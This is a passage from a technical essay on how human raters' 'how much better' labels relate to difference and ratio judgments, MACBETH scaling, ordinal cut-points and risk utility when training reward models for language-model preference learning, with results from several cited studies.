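which brings the differences in s back in. A theory based on subtraction needs only one scale for all six tasks. This is an argument from simplicity, and it assumes that people use the same values in every task.

Whitfill and Slocum's labelers were judging a ratio of two differences when they valued one improvement relative to another. The likeableness experiment suggests people can do this.

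### Evidence for two comparisons

Rule, Curtis and Mullin (1981), in *Subjective ratios and differences in perceived heaviness*, did find that judgments of ratios and differences put pairs of weights in two different orders. They used eight weights, spaced so that the two orders would differ as much as possible. Fifteen people judged the difference within each of 28 pairs. Eight groups of ten judged ratios, each group using a different standard, in case people given several standards blended them.

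In *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*, Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984) repeated the experiment with the same weights, but had each of 24 people judge both the "ratios" and the "differences" for all 64 combinations. Twenty-one ranked the combinations in essentially the same order under both instructions. Of the other three, one volunteered that he had numbered the weights from 1 to 8 and calculated his answers.

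Mellers and colleagues then gave each of 32 other people only one standard. Changing both the standard and the examples could make the answers look consistent or inconsistent with a ratio model, so the two orders in the earlier study may reflect how different groups used numbers. This explanation is incomplete, because groups given examples similar to the earlier study's did not reproduce its order either. Mellers and colleagues could not identify the cause.

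How people compare two things may matter more than which question they are asked. In *Judgments of differences and ratios of subjective heaviness*, Masin and Brancaccio (2017) had students lift unseen cans and gave them no numerical examples. Twenty students lifted the cans one after the other with the same hand, and their answers fitted subtraction whether they were asked for differences or ratios. Another twenty lifted two cans at once, one in each hand, and their answers spread out somewhat as ratios would under both instructions. The groups were small, and this spread was only marginally significant when students were asked for differences.

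Experiments without numbers provide stronger evidence against the idea that people make only one kind of comparison. In *Ratios and differences in perceptual comparison*, Wilson, Morton and colleagues (2018) showed people two stimuli that varied in brightness, number of dots or area. People responded by clicking along a bar and received feedback based on either the ratio or the difference. They learned to judge both, and their responses correlated with the correct ones at an average of 0.94 for ratios and 0.95 for differences. Wilson and colleagues conclude that Torgerson's conjecture, as applied to their task, is "fundamentally false".

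This shows that people can learn to respond to either relation, but not which one they use when asked how much better one thing is than another. Morton, Wilson and colleagues come closer to answering this in *Spontaneous small ratio production in perceptual comparison task*. They asked 47 adults to judge how similar two lengths or brightnesses were, without feedback or instructions on how to compare them, and report that people produced ratios of the smaller to the larger.

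In *Non-symbolic estimation of big and small ratios with accurate and noisy feedback*, Morton, Grice and colleagues (2024) found that people learned ratios and differences about equally well, though individual data suggested a leaning towards differences. They write that older studies, in which people answered with numbers or ratings, reached no clear consensus, although most favored a single comparison, usually subtraction.

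### What ratio-based labels would do

Suppose the medical rater's strength of preference follows a scale s, with the harmful answer C at 1, the vague answer B at 4 and the correct answer A at 6. B is then 60% of the way from C to A, as before. If the rater's labels depend on ratios, B is 4 times as good as C, and A is 1.5 times as good as B.

A developer who treats these labels as differences will recover L = log s instead of s. On that scale the answers score 0, 1.39 and 1.79, which puts B 77% of the way from C to A. An agent that maximizes average L will choose B over an attempt that produces either A or C, unless the attempt has at least a 77% chance of producing A. If the agent maximized average s, the threshold would be 60%.

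The error also distorts any estimate of the rater's attitude to risk. This rater demanded an 80% chance of A before gambling, so a developer who compared 80% with 77% would think that strength of preference explained almost all of the rater's demand and risk attitude almost none. Another rater might have the same s and gamble whenever the chance exceeded 60%. That rater is neutral to risk once we account for strength of preference, but would appear to the developer to seek risk.

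More generally, suppose a rater's risk utility is a power of s, so that u = sᵏ. Because s = e^L, this is the same as u = e^(kL). Decision theorists call this exponential form a constant relative risk attitude. So a rater who labels by ratios can give exactly the same labels and answers to lottery questions as a rater who labels by differences and has a constant relative risk attitude.

The size of the distortion depends on where the rater places zero. If we add 9 to every score, the answers become 10, 13 and 15. The differences stay the same, but the logarithms now put B only 65% of the way from C to A. If the rater considers a harmful answer worse than nothing, its score is negative and has no logarithm. Response quality seems closer to likeableness and prestige than to weight, and has no obvious zero, so subtraction is the more plausible assumption for margin labels. However, none of these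 experiments used chatbot responses.

Developers could also make the opposite mistake by asking "how many times better?" and taking the answers literally. Mellers and colleagues give a similar warning about Thomas Saaty's 1977 method for policy decisions, which derives the importance of considerations from ratio judgments. If people actually subtract when asked for ratios, the weights are exponentials of the importance they feel. Three considerations with felt importance of 1, 2 and 3 could receive weights of 2, 4 and 8.

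## How can words about differences be turned into numbers?

If raters compare answers by subtraction, a label such as "slightly better" describes a difference in value but does not give it a number. In 1994, Bana e Costa and Vansnick introduced MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique), a decision analysis method for turning such labels into numbers.

In MACBETH, a person considers one pair at a time and can answer with a word for the size of the difference. *A new approach (MACBETH) to the problem of constructing a cardinal value function* describes frequent criticism of older techniques for making people compare two pairs and say which difference is larger.

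### The matrix

The person first ranks the options. For each pair, they then choose one of seven categories for the difference in attractiveness: none, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. With n options, the answers fill half of a square matrix, with one cell for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Judging only the n − 1 neighboring pairs is enough to produce a scale, but the extra judgments allow a check for contradictions and narrow the range of scales that fit.

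The consistency test assumes only that a higher category means a larger difference, so it also works for margin labels. Suppose the medical rater marks A over B "slightly better", B over C "better" and A over C "significantly better". With v(A) = 1 and v(C) = 0, the first two labels imply that v(B) is above 0.5. The third adds no information beyond the ranking. The rater's value for B (0.6) and risk utility for B (0.8) both fit the labels.

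### Adding a fourth answer

Let D be a reply that only tells the patient to see a doctor, which the rater ranks between B and C. The rater now labels all six pairs:

| | over B | over D | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Slightly better | Significantly better | Significantly better |
| **B** | | Slightly better | Better |
| **D** | | | Better |

No scale fits these labels, even though they never get weaker from left to right along a row or from bottom to top in a column. A over B has a weaker label than D over C, so the step from B to A must be smaller than the step from C to D. Adding the step from D to B to both sides shows that the step from D to A must be smaller than the step from C to B. But the label for A over D is stronger than the label for B over C.

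Changing any one of these four labels by one grade would remove the contradiction. The MACBETH software detects such conflicts and suggests repairs, but only the rater can say which label was a mistake. Suppose the label for D over C should have been "slightly better". The labels are then consistent, but B could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. "Slightly better" is the lowest grade, so no label sets a minimum size for the step from B to A.

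MACBETH's finer categories narrow the range of scores that fit. Suppose the rater judges the preference for B over D and for D over C as very weak, A over B as weak, B over C as moderate, A over D as strong, and A over C as very strong. The step from B to A is then larger than each of the two steps from C up to B, but smaller than both together. If its size is g, then v(B) = 1 − g lies between g and 2g. This puts g between ⅓ and ½ and v(B) between 0.5 and 0.67, so a score of 0.8 for B no longer fits.

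### Choosing one scale

A linear program then picks one scale from the many that fit. (The 1994 version used a chain of four such programs. Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick (2004), in *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH*, survey the later theory.) The standard version sets the worst option at 0 and makes the best option's score as small as possible, under three rules:

- Options with no difference between them get equal scores.
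- A pair in category k, counting very weak as 1 and extreme as 6, has a gap of at least k units.
- If one pair is j categories above another, its gap is at least j units larger.

In the example, B over C is two categories above B over D, so the gap from C to B must be at least two units larger than the gap from D to B. With C at 0, D must be at 2 or higher. By the same reasoning, B is at least two units above D. A's gap over B is one category higher than B's gap over D, so A is at least three units above B. The smallest solution is C = 0, D = 2, B = 4 and A = 7. Dividing by 7 gives v(D) = 0.29 and v(B) = 0.57.

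The last step is to discuss the scores. The software shows how far each score can move, with the others fixed, before it violates a judgment. B can move between 0.50 and 0.64, so a rater who thinks 0.57 is too low can raise it to 0.6. With B at 0.6, D can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Is the result a measurement?

Critics object that the judgments do not determine the scale. The program's choice depends on a convention, which is to use the smallest numbers that allow one unit per category. With only A, B and C, a rater could express the same order of differences in several ways, and each would give B a different score:

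| A over B | B over C | A over C | Program's score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Weak | Moderate | 0.67 |
| Weak | Moderate | Strong | 0.60 |
| Strong | Very strong | Extreme | 0.56 |

The second row matches the rater's own 0.6 only by chance, since the words alone allow any score between 0.5 and 1 in all three rows.

Bana e Costa and Vansnick reply that MACBETH's output is a proposal, intended as a basis for discussion, and that the person must validate its intervals. In *A career choice problem*, Bana e Costa and Chagas (2002) likewise use the software to check one man's answers as he gives them, and then discuss the resulting scale with him.

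This is a fair reply, but it means that much of the measurement happens in the discussion. To validate 0.57, the rater has to consider whether the improvement from C to B is a third larger than the improvement from B to A. MACBETH was meant to avoid such comparisons between two pairs, although correcting a proposed number may be easier than producing one from nothing.

As with the doctor's cities, an analyst can also keep every scale that fits and rely only on conclusions that hold on all of them. With B between 0.5 and 0.67, an agent that maximizes average v should attempt a full answer on every scale when the chance of A is 70%, but at 60% the decision depends on the scale.

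### Leaving out the discussion

In *Valuing health states* (Oliveira, Agostinho and colleagues, 2018), 243 Portuguese adults ranked a set of health states in an online survey, gave nine MACBETH judgments each, and stated how many years in perfect health would be equivalent to ten years in each state. The researchers did not go back to the respondents to check the program's scale. They treated it as tacitly accepted, arguing that people often accept it unchanged in practice.

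They had to exclude 43.6% of respondents because their verbal judgments were inconsistent. This is a high rate, since seven of the nine judgments compared neighbors in the respondent's own ranking and couldn't contradict one another, so the conflicts came from adding just two more comparisons. In a face-to-face session, respondents would have had a chance to revise their answers, but annotators who label preference data usually don't get one.

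Among the respondents who remained, the average scores from words and from years correlated at 0.96. In one of the survey's four groups, Oliveira and colleagues also checked whether each person's year-based scores were compatible with that person's own verbal judgments, and none were. One pair out of order is enough to fail this strict test, and a year may not be a constant unit of value. Even so, the close agreement between averages did not mean that the numbers represented any one person's judgments.

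More respondents preferred giving judgments in words (48%) than in numbers (22%), and the rest had no preference. This supports asking for words, though it doesn't show that the resulting scale is right.

### Asking which preference is stronger

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes its training method as grounded in MACBETH, but its annotators answer a different question. An annotator again compares two pairs, each made up of a better and a worse response to a prompt, and decides which preference is stronger.

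They argue that a single two-way choice is natural for people and more consistent across annotators than a grade. The studies they cite found that people judge items more reliably by comparing them than by rating them. But comparing two differences is harder than comparing two items, and the paper includes no human answers to its question. One clear advantage of the question over a matrix for a single prompt is that the two preferences can come from different prompts, so a rater could say directly that correcting a dangerous dose matters more than correcting a spelling error.

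The method uses the weaker preference to set the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak).

Each Δ is the reward gap within one preference. At every step, training holds Δ_weak fixed and updates the model only to widen Δ_strong. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The team applied this to DPO, taking Δ_weak from a slowly updated copy of the model and limiting it to between 0 and 10 to keep training stable.

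Here the margin comes from the model's current rewards instead of from the developer, and the annotator only ranks the differences by strength. Suppose the annotator judges the preference for B over C to be stronger than the preference for A over B, and the rewards of A and C are 1 and 0. The loss is 0.80 if B's reward is 0.4, 0.60 if it is 0.6, and 0.44 if it is 0.8. As Chittepu and colleagues say, such comparisons yield continuous margins instead of a few coarse grades, but many different sets of margins satisfy the same comparisons, as in the example of the doctor's five cities.

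### Data and results

The main experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs of responses scored by language models. The team made 120,000 comparisons between pairs, counting the pair with the larger difference in scores as the stronger preference, and then discarded the scores. Comparisons made by subtracting scores always fit a numerical scale, so these experiments can't show whether human comparisons would.

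The team chose the comparisons in two ways. Balanced sampling, which they call iterative, pairs every preference with two weaker ones. Random sampling pairs preferences by chance. A preference's own gap widens only when it is the stronger of the two, so random sampling trains on the strongest preferences about four times each, on a middling one about twice, and on the weakest hardly at all. Random sampling therefore partly weights preferences by their strength.

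The baselines were ordinary DPO, DPO with a margin of 1 for every pair, and two versions that used the score differences directly, as margins or as weights. These are the results for a three-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Picks the higher-scored response | Wins against ordinary DPO | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
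| Score differences as margins | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score differences as weights | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Comparisons, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Comparisons, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Random comparisons gave the best written answers. Their lead over score margins in the middle column is about one point, which is no larger than the margins of error. The judge there was also a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. The lead on AlpacaEval is clearer, and an eight-billion-parameter model showed larger leads on both measures (63% against 59%, and 14.6% against 11.2%). So using the order of the differences worked at least as well as using their sizes, which is encouraging for anyone who doubts that annotators can supply sizes.

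Compared with random sampling, balanced comparisons made the model much better at picking the higher-scored response, but it made more mistakes on strong preferences and fewer on weak ones, and it wrote worse answers. Accuracy doesn't reflect this trade-off because it counts every pair equally.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons for 5,000 preferences. The resulting model beat ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time, while the model trained with score margins beat it 56.9% of the time. The two models scored similarly on AlpacaEval (11.1% and 10.4%), and all the methods had similar overall scores on RewardBench.

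This experiment is closer to real annotation, but the instructions to GPT-4.1-mini define a strong preference as one where the chosen response is "clearly better". Their example is a request for a poem about dogs, where one response is about dogs and the other is about cats. That difference is easy to see but not obviously important. The comparisons may therefore mix the size of the difference with certainty about which response is better, as margin labels do.

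### How much do the comparisons contribute?

The new method trains on twice as many examples as the baselines. To check whether this explained its advantage, Chittepu and colleagues trained the baselines for a second pass over the data. The best baseline then won 59.5% of contests, still below the new method's 62.4%.

In the paper's test with only 7,500 preferences, the method won up to 77% of contests, while score margins won 60%. Reaching 77% required four or more comparisons per preference. With one comparison per preference, which matches the baselines' number of training examples, random sampling won 57%. The second-pass check covered only the full dataset, so extra training may explain some of the gain in this smaller test.

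The team also corrupted the comparisons, flipping close ones more often than clear ones. At the highest noise level, a comparison between two score differences 2 points apart would be correct only 53% of the time. Random sampling still won 59% of the time against ordinary DPO, which the team takes as evidence that the method tolerates annotators' mistakes. But comparisons barely better than coin flips contain very little information about strength of preference, so much of the improvement over ordinary DPO may come from other parts of the method, such as a margin that grows during training. In a separate test that flipped comparisons regardless of how close they were, the win rate did fall as the noise increased, which suggests that the order of the differences contributes something.

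## Are the steps between the verbal grades equal?

Comparisons between pairs, as Chittepu and colleagues collect them, need no numbers for the grades. Most other methods do. A developer who scores "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" as 1, 2 and 3, and treats the scores as differences in value, assumes that:

- the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "significantly better";
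- every rater uses the same steps on every prompt;
- a larger improvement can always get a larger number.

The last assumption fails on any scale with a top grade.

### The ceiling

Suppose a rater finds answer A significantly better than B, and B significantly better than C. Each gap counts as 3, and differences add, so A should be 6 above C. But the highest grade the rater can give A over C is 3, so the grades are inconsistent even though the rater made no mistake.

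If a developer fits scores to these three labels by least squares, the best fit puts A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C. That puts A 4 points above C, so all three gaps are off by a point. Soft labels have the same problem. The targets described earlier correspond to a gap of 6.6 for every pair, but the loss is lowest when the gaps are about 5.9 for A over B, 5.9 for B over C and 11.8 for A over C. A margin term works better because it doesn't penalize a gap for being too large. If A is 6 points above C and the margin is 3, the loss for that pair is only 0.05.

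The HelpSteer datasets can hardly show how often this happens, since they contain almost no closed loops of comparisons.

### Does it matter if the steps are unequal?

Suppose chatbots X and Y both beat a rival on every prompt. X's answers are always rated "better", while Y's are rated "slightly better" half the time and "significantly better" the other half. If "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are scored 1, 2 and 3, both chatbots average 2. If the scores are 1, 2 and 5, Y leads by 3 to 2. If they are 1, 2 and 2.5, X leads by 2 to 1.75.

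All three sets of numbers preserve the order of the grades, which is why Stevens's rule requires an interval scale for averages but not for medians or percentiles.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord made fun of the rule against averaging in a 1953 story about football shirts. A statistician averages the shirt numbers to settle whether one team's are suspiciously low, and the calculation works even though the numbers measure nothing. A more practical defense of averaging is that many conclusions hold for any reasonable choice of scores. If the three grades are equally common, scores of 1, 2, 3 and scores of 1, 2, 5 correlate at 0.96, so a researcher studying what predicts the grades would get much the same answer from either.

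This supports most uses of rating scales, but not treating grades as amounts of reward. The upper step is as large as the lower one in the first set of scores and three times as large in the second. A developer who needs the size of the gap can't ignore this difference, however well the two sets correlate.

Stevens also had a reason to expect unequal steps. Stevens (1957, *On the psychophysical law*) separated sensations that vary in amount, such as loudness, from those that vary in kind or position, such as pitch. Just noticeable differences are about equal in perceived size for pitch but not for sensations that vary in amount, and category ratings also differ between the two kinds. "How much better" asks about an amount, so it seems to belong with loudness. But Stevens relied on people's numerical estimates of magnitude, which Birnbaum's experiments on ratios and differences give reason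 to doubt.

### Grades depend on what else the rater has seen

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people rate an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest items in view, and partly by its rank among them. In the version given in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, the judgment is

J = wR + (1 − w)F.

R is the item's position in the range and F is its rank, both scaled from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on range.

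Here is what this theory, called range-frequency theory, would imply for margin labels. Suppose a rater weights range and rank equally and divides J into three equal parts, one for each grade. The rater sees two batches of improvements whose true sizes run from 1 to 11:

| | Mostly small improvements | Mostly large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes in the batch | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 11 | 1, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11 |
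| "Slightly better" | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 5 |
| "Better" | 4, 5 | 8 |
| "Significantly better" | 11 | 9, 10, 11 |

An improvement of size 5 is labeled "better" in the first batch because it ranks fifth from the bottom there, but "slightly better" in the second because it ranks only second from the bottom.

*Being paid relatively well most of the time* cites support for the theory from judgments of sweetness, tips, wages and personalities. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, had people judge the darkness of dot patterns and varied how the patterns were spaced. The spacing affected category ratings and open-ended magnitude estimates similarly, so letting raters choose their own numbers would not remove the problem. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, say that when people compare or combine two items, the distributions of the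 first items, the second items and the combined impressions could all matter. A margin label could therefore depend on how good the recent responses were as well as on the recent gaps between them.

In Llama 2's preference data, the lowest grade became much more common as the models improved, so the annotators were not judging by rank alone. If they had been, each grade's share of pairs would have stayed roughly the same from week to week. They may still have partly adjusted their standards, in which case "significantly better" in the last batch means a smaller improvement than it did in the first.

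### Learning where the grades begin

Ordinal regression lets a developer use the order of the grades without choosing numbers for them. It assumes that a rater perceives the reward gap s plus random noise, and that cut-points divide the range of perceived gaps into grades. Training estimates the cut-points together with the rewards.

For example, suppose that "slightly better" begins at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "significantly better" at 3.5. If the noise is logistic, the chance of a "better" for a pair with gap s is

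P("better") = σ(3.5 − s) − σ(1.5 − s).

At s = 2, this is 44%. The same pair gets "significantly better" 18% of the time, "slightly better" 20%, and no clear preference 11%, and annotators prefer the other response 8% of the time.

The steps need not be equal. In this example, "better" covers an interval twice as wide as "slightly better". The top grade has no upper limit, which removes the ceiling problem. If A is 4 above B and 8 above C, "significantly better" is the most likely label for both pairs.

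Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues applied this method to the seven signed grades of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). In their best version, the cut-points for the two directions mirror each other. They compared it with fixed margins, weights and soft labels on three base models of seven or eight billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a test that includes subtle errors and differences of style.

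| Base model and data | RewardBench, fixed margins | RewardBench, learned cut-points | RM-Bench, fixed margins | RM-Bench, learned cut-points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 84.3 | 65.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 60.7 | 64.7 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 74.9 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
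| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 |

Learned cut-points raised scores by an average of about 3 points on RewardBench and 1 point on RM-Bench. They had the best score of the six methods in 7 of the 12 comparisons. These results come from a single random seed, and neither benchmark measures the size of the gaps.

### Does the model predict the grades?

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested this directly. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the Llama version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. On HelpSteer3, the figures were about 55% and 85%.

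The HelpSteer2 figures show that the model has learned something about strength of preference, but not much. Many of that dataset's grades are zero or "slightly better", so even always guessing zero would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time.

For comparison, the team froze reward models trained with margins, weights or soft labels, then fitted cut-points to them. The best of these models came within one grade only 48.7% of the time. That is worse than always guessing zero, which suggests that something went wrong with the fitting, though the team concludes that cut-points must be learned during training. A likely cause of the poor result is that the team fitted the cut-points on the same pairs used to train the reward models, where the gaps were unusually wide. On those pairs, the margin model came within one grade 77.8% of the time.

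Another of the paper's results depends on the unit of reward. When the ordinal model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, its average reward gap was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. However, they restrained the size of the rewards only in the ordinal model. Dividing all the Bradley–Terry rewards by eight would shrink that model's average gap about as much without changing any rankings. The ordinal model did make fewer errors (282 against 433), and that count doesn't depend on the unit.

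### Shifting every label

Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels by one grade before training. When they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original labels. They conclude that the learned cut-points absorb systematic biases in how annotators grade.

The direction of each shift was random, though, with up and down equally likely (labels at either end of the scale could also stay the same). A "slightly better" became a tie or a "better", and no label changed from favoring one response to favoring the other. The benchmark score was no lower, even though a "better" after the shift could have started as a "slightly better" or a "significantly better". Replacing half the labels with random ones, which does reverse many preferences, lowered the score to 75.7%.

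So the benchmark score depends mainly on the direction of the labels and hardly at all on their exact strength, which makes it a poor test of whether the steps are equal. If every annotator really graded one step too generously, learned cut-points could move to compensate, although the top two grades would merge. The experiment didn't test this.

### Where the spacing comes from

Afsharrad and colleagues plot their learned cut-points without listing the values, so the paper gives no figures to compare with 1, 2 and 3. The values would be hard to interpret anyway, because they can grow without limit. The team proves that if a model places every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all the rewards and cut-points by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. In a run with no restraint, the cut-points kept growing, and the outermost grew fastest.

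To prevent this, the team adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared cut-points. Because of the squaring, the penalty pulls hardest on the outermost cut-points, so it tends to narrow the upper steps. The team tuned the penalty's strength, mostly between 0.1 and 5, and used different values for different models and datasets. The spacing therefore depends partly on the strength chosen.

It also depends on the assumed noise. Suppose many raters grade pairs of equally good responses. In one given direction, 30% report at least "slightly better", 10% at least "better" and 2% "significantly better". We can work out the cut-points that would produce these shares under different noise distributions:

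| Assumed noise | Three cut-points | Lower step | Upper step | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.52, 1.28, 2.05 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| Logistic | 0.85, 2.20, 3.89 | 1.35 | 1.70 | 1.26 |
| Laplace (heavier tails) | 0.51, 1.61, 3.22 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.46 |

The same answers from raters give equal steps if the noise is assumed to be normal and clearly unequal steps if it is assumed to be logistic. Developers use the logistic distribution because it gives the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two possible verdicts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explains that this model is the special case in which the perceived quality of each response follows a Gumbel distribution.

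More raters per pair could help to choose between the normal and logistic distributions. If a pair's gap lies exactly at the start of "better", half the raters will give it that grade or higher. The normal version predicts that 22% of all raters will say "significantly better", and the logistic version predicts 16%. A few hundred raters per pair could be enough to distinguish these predictions, but the HelpSteer datasets have only a few.

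Even this test assumes that the noise is equally large for small and large gaps, and that raters apply the same cut-points to every pair. Khorasani and colleagues point out that if the cut-points can vary freely between prompts, they can account for any difference in noise between prompts. A prompt with many "significantly better" labels might have large gaps, little noise or low cut-points. The interval scale that ordinal regression produces therefore comes partly from these assumptions.

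### Telling raters what the grades mean

Another option is to define the grades in advance. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. "Better" then means 100% and a tie means 50%, and training uses these percentages as soft labels.

This makes the steps equal in probability, but not in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1, and a 100% preference to an infinite gap. The definition also asks annotators to predict how many people would agree with them, instead of how much better one response is. A response that only corrects a spelling error would then earn the top grade, because annotators would expect everyone to prefer it. Liu and colleagues' method needs these predictions to be right on average. To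 defend this assumption, Liu and colleagues cite the statistician Francis Galton's report that 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged within a pound of the truth. Predicting agreement may well be easier than judging a difference in value, but the resulting labels measure only agreement.

### Differences between raters

Raters may also have different cut-points. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested stated strength as a training signal, they allowed for this by comparing "slight" and "clear" preferences only within each rater's answers.

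The best measurements come from ratings of single responses. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset who scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Some used a narrow part of the scale and some a wide part, and their baselines differed. Raj modeled each person's score as

score = slope × reward + offset.

Giving each person their own slope and offset, both pulled towards the population average, reduced the typical error on held-out scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Raj tested whether six personal characteristics, including age, education and politics, could replace the individual fits. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained under 2% of the variation in one of the two quantities.

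Most of the improvement came from the offsets, since it appeared even when Raj scrambled the rewards. This favors margin labels because when someone compares two responses, the offset applies to both and cancels out, leaving slope × (difference in reward). Only the differences in slope remain, and they contributed less. People who grade pairs may still disagree about where "significantly better" begins, which scores for single responses can't show.

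*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' preferences about mental healthcare, fits a Bradley–Terry model with a slope and an offset for each clinician. It limits the slopes to between 0.5 and 2, so the same difference between two answers can count up to four times as much for one clinician as for another.

Individual raters are not very consistent either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before 68% of the time. Consistency was so low for "slightly better" that the team tested its models only on "much better" pairs. The sample is small, but it suggests that the lowest grade may not reliably show even which response a person prefers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends having annotators rate some clear-cut items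 repeatedly to measure how much their ratings vary by chance. The same check on margin labels would help distinguish raters who use different cut-points from raters who are inconsistent.

HelpSteer2's published grades are averages, which hide these differences. Averaging already treats the steps as equal, and it means that the cut-points Afsharrad and colleagues learned from these grades describe a mixture of annotators and may not fit any one of them. Fitting separate cut-points would require many individual labels from each annotator. Even then, someone who often writes "significantly better" may feel the differences more strongly than other people do, or may just need a smaller difference to use the phrase, and the labels would look the same in both cases.

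## How does value under certainty relate to utility under risk?

Even if margin labels measured differences perfectly, they would give a developer only the value function v. An agent that takes risks also needs the risk utility u. Both scales rank sure outcomes in the same order, and two outcomes with the same v must have the same u, since the rater is indifferent between them. A single increasing function f therefore converts one scale into the other:

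u(x) = f(v(x)).

In the medical example, f maps 0 to 0, 0.6 to 0.8 and 1 to 1. The ranking alone implies only that f is increasing.

Dyer and Sarin use f to separate attitudes to risk from strength of preference. They imagine someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin flip between eight oranges and none. The flip yields four oranges on average, so economists would normally call this person risk averse. But suppose going from no oranges to three is as large an improvement for them as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then halfway in value between none and eight, so the coin flip has the same average value as the sure option. The person cares less about each extra orange, and the risk itself makes no difference. Dyer and Sarin call this person relatively risk neutral.

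Bell and Raiffa (1988) give a similar example with money in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion*. Someone is indifferent between $1,500 for certain and a coin flip between $0 and $5,000, which pays $2,500 on average. The $1,000 gap could arise because the person values the first $2,500 far more than the second, because the gamble makes them nervous, or both.

To separate the two, we can ask the person which sum is halfway in value between $0 and $5,000. If the answer is $2,000, diminishing value accounts for $500 of the gap and the relative risk attitude for the other $500. If the answer is $1,200, the person is relatively risk prone, because they rate the gamble above its average value, though they are still risk averse on the usual definition.

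### Splitting risk aversion in two

The usual measure of risk aversion, due to the statistician John Pratt and the economist Kenneth Arrow, is −u″/u′. Here u′ is the slope of u, and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The measure is positive when u flattens out as x increases. Differentiating u = f(v) twice gives

u′ = f′(v) · v′

u″ = f″(v) · (v′)² + f′(v) · v″.

Dividing the second line by the first and changing the sign gives Dyer and Sarin's main result:

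−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ · (−f″/f′).

The left side is total risk aversion. The first term on the right measures how quickly extra units of x lose value. The relative risk attitude is −f″/f′, which is positive for someone relatively risk averse and negative for someone relatively risk prone. It is a rate per unit of value, and multiplying by v′ converts it into a rate per unit of x, such as per dollar or per orange.

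For example, suppose x is a person's wealth, v = ln x and u = −1/x. Then u = f(v) = −e^(−v), and the relative risk attitude is 1 at every level of v. Diminishing value contributes 1/x to total risk aversion, and the relative risk attitude contributes another 1/x.

If a person with $10,000 finds $9,900 for certain as good as a coin flip between $9,000 and $11,000, they would pay up to $100 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. If the sum they value halfway between $9,000 and $11,000 is about $9,950, then about $50 of that $100 comes from the diminishing value of extra money and about $50 from aversion to risk itself.

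With $20,000, the same person would pay only $50 to avoid the same gamble, even though f has not changed. Dyer and Sarin suggest that a constant relative risk attitude may help explain why describing people as less risk averse when they are richer seems natural.

(Economists also use "relative risk aversion" for a different quantity, −x·u″/u′. To avoid confusion, Fleisher (1985), in *A New Measure of Attitude Towards Risk*, calls Dyer and Sarin's concept intrinsic risk aversion.)

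Fleisher gives an example in which someone's attitude to risk seems to change when only v differs and f stays a straight line. The person can have $4 worth of services for certain or a coin flip between $2 worth and $6 worth. If the services come from a tractor, their value rises evenly with the amount, so the person is indifferent. If they come from a car, their value is 3 for $2 worth, 5 for $4 worth and 8 for $6 worth. The person then prefers the coin flip, because its average value is 5.5 and the certain option's value is 5.

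Dyer and Sarin conjecture that a person's relative risk attitude is the same for every attribute of an outcome. Someone choosing a car, for example, may find lottery questions about its cost easy but lottery questions about its appearance confusing. If the conjecture holds, an analyst could work out f from the answers about cost and apply it to the person's value function for appearance, provided that both value functions use the same unit.

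The formula with v′ and v″ requires a quantity x, such as money. Chatbot answers aren't quantities, so for them we have to use f directly.

### A constant relative risk attitude

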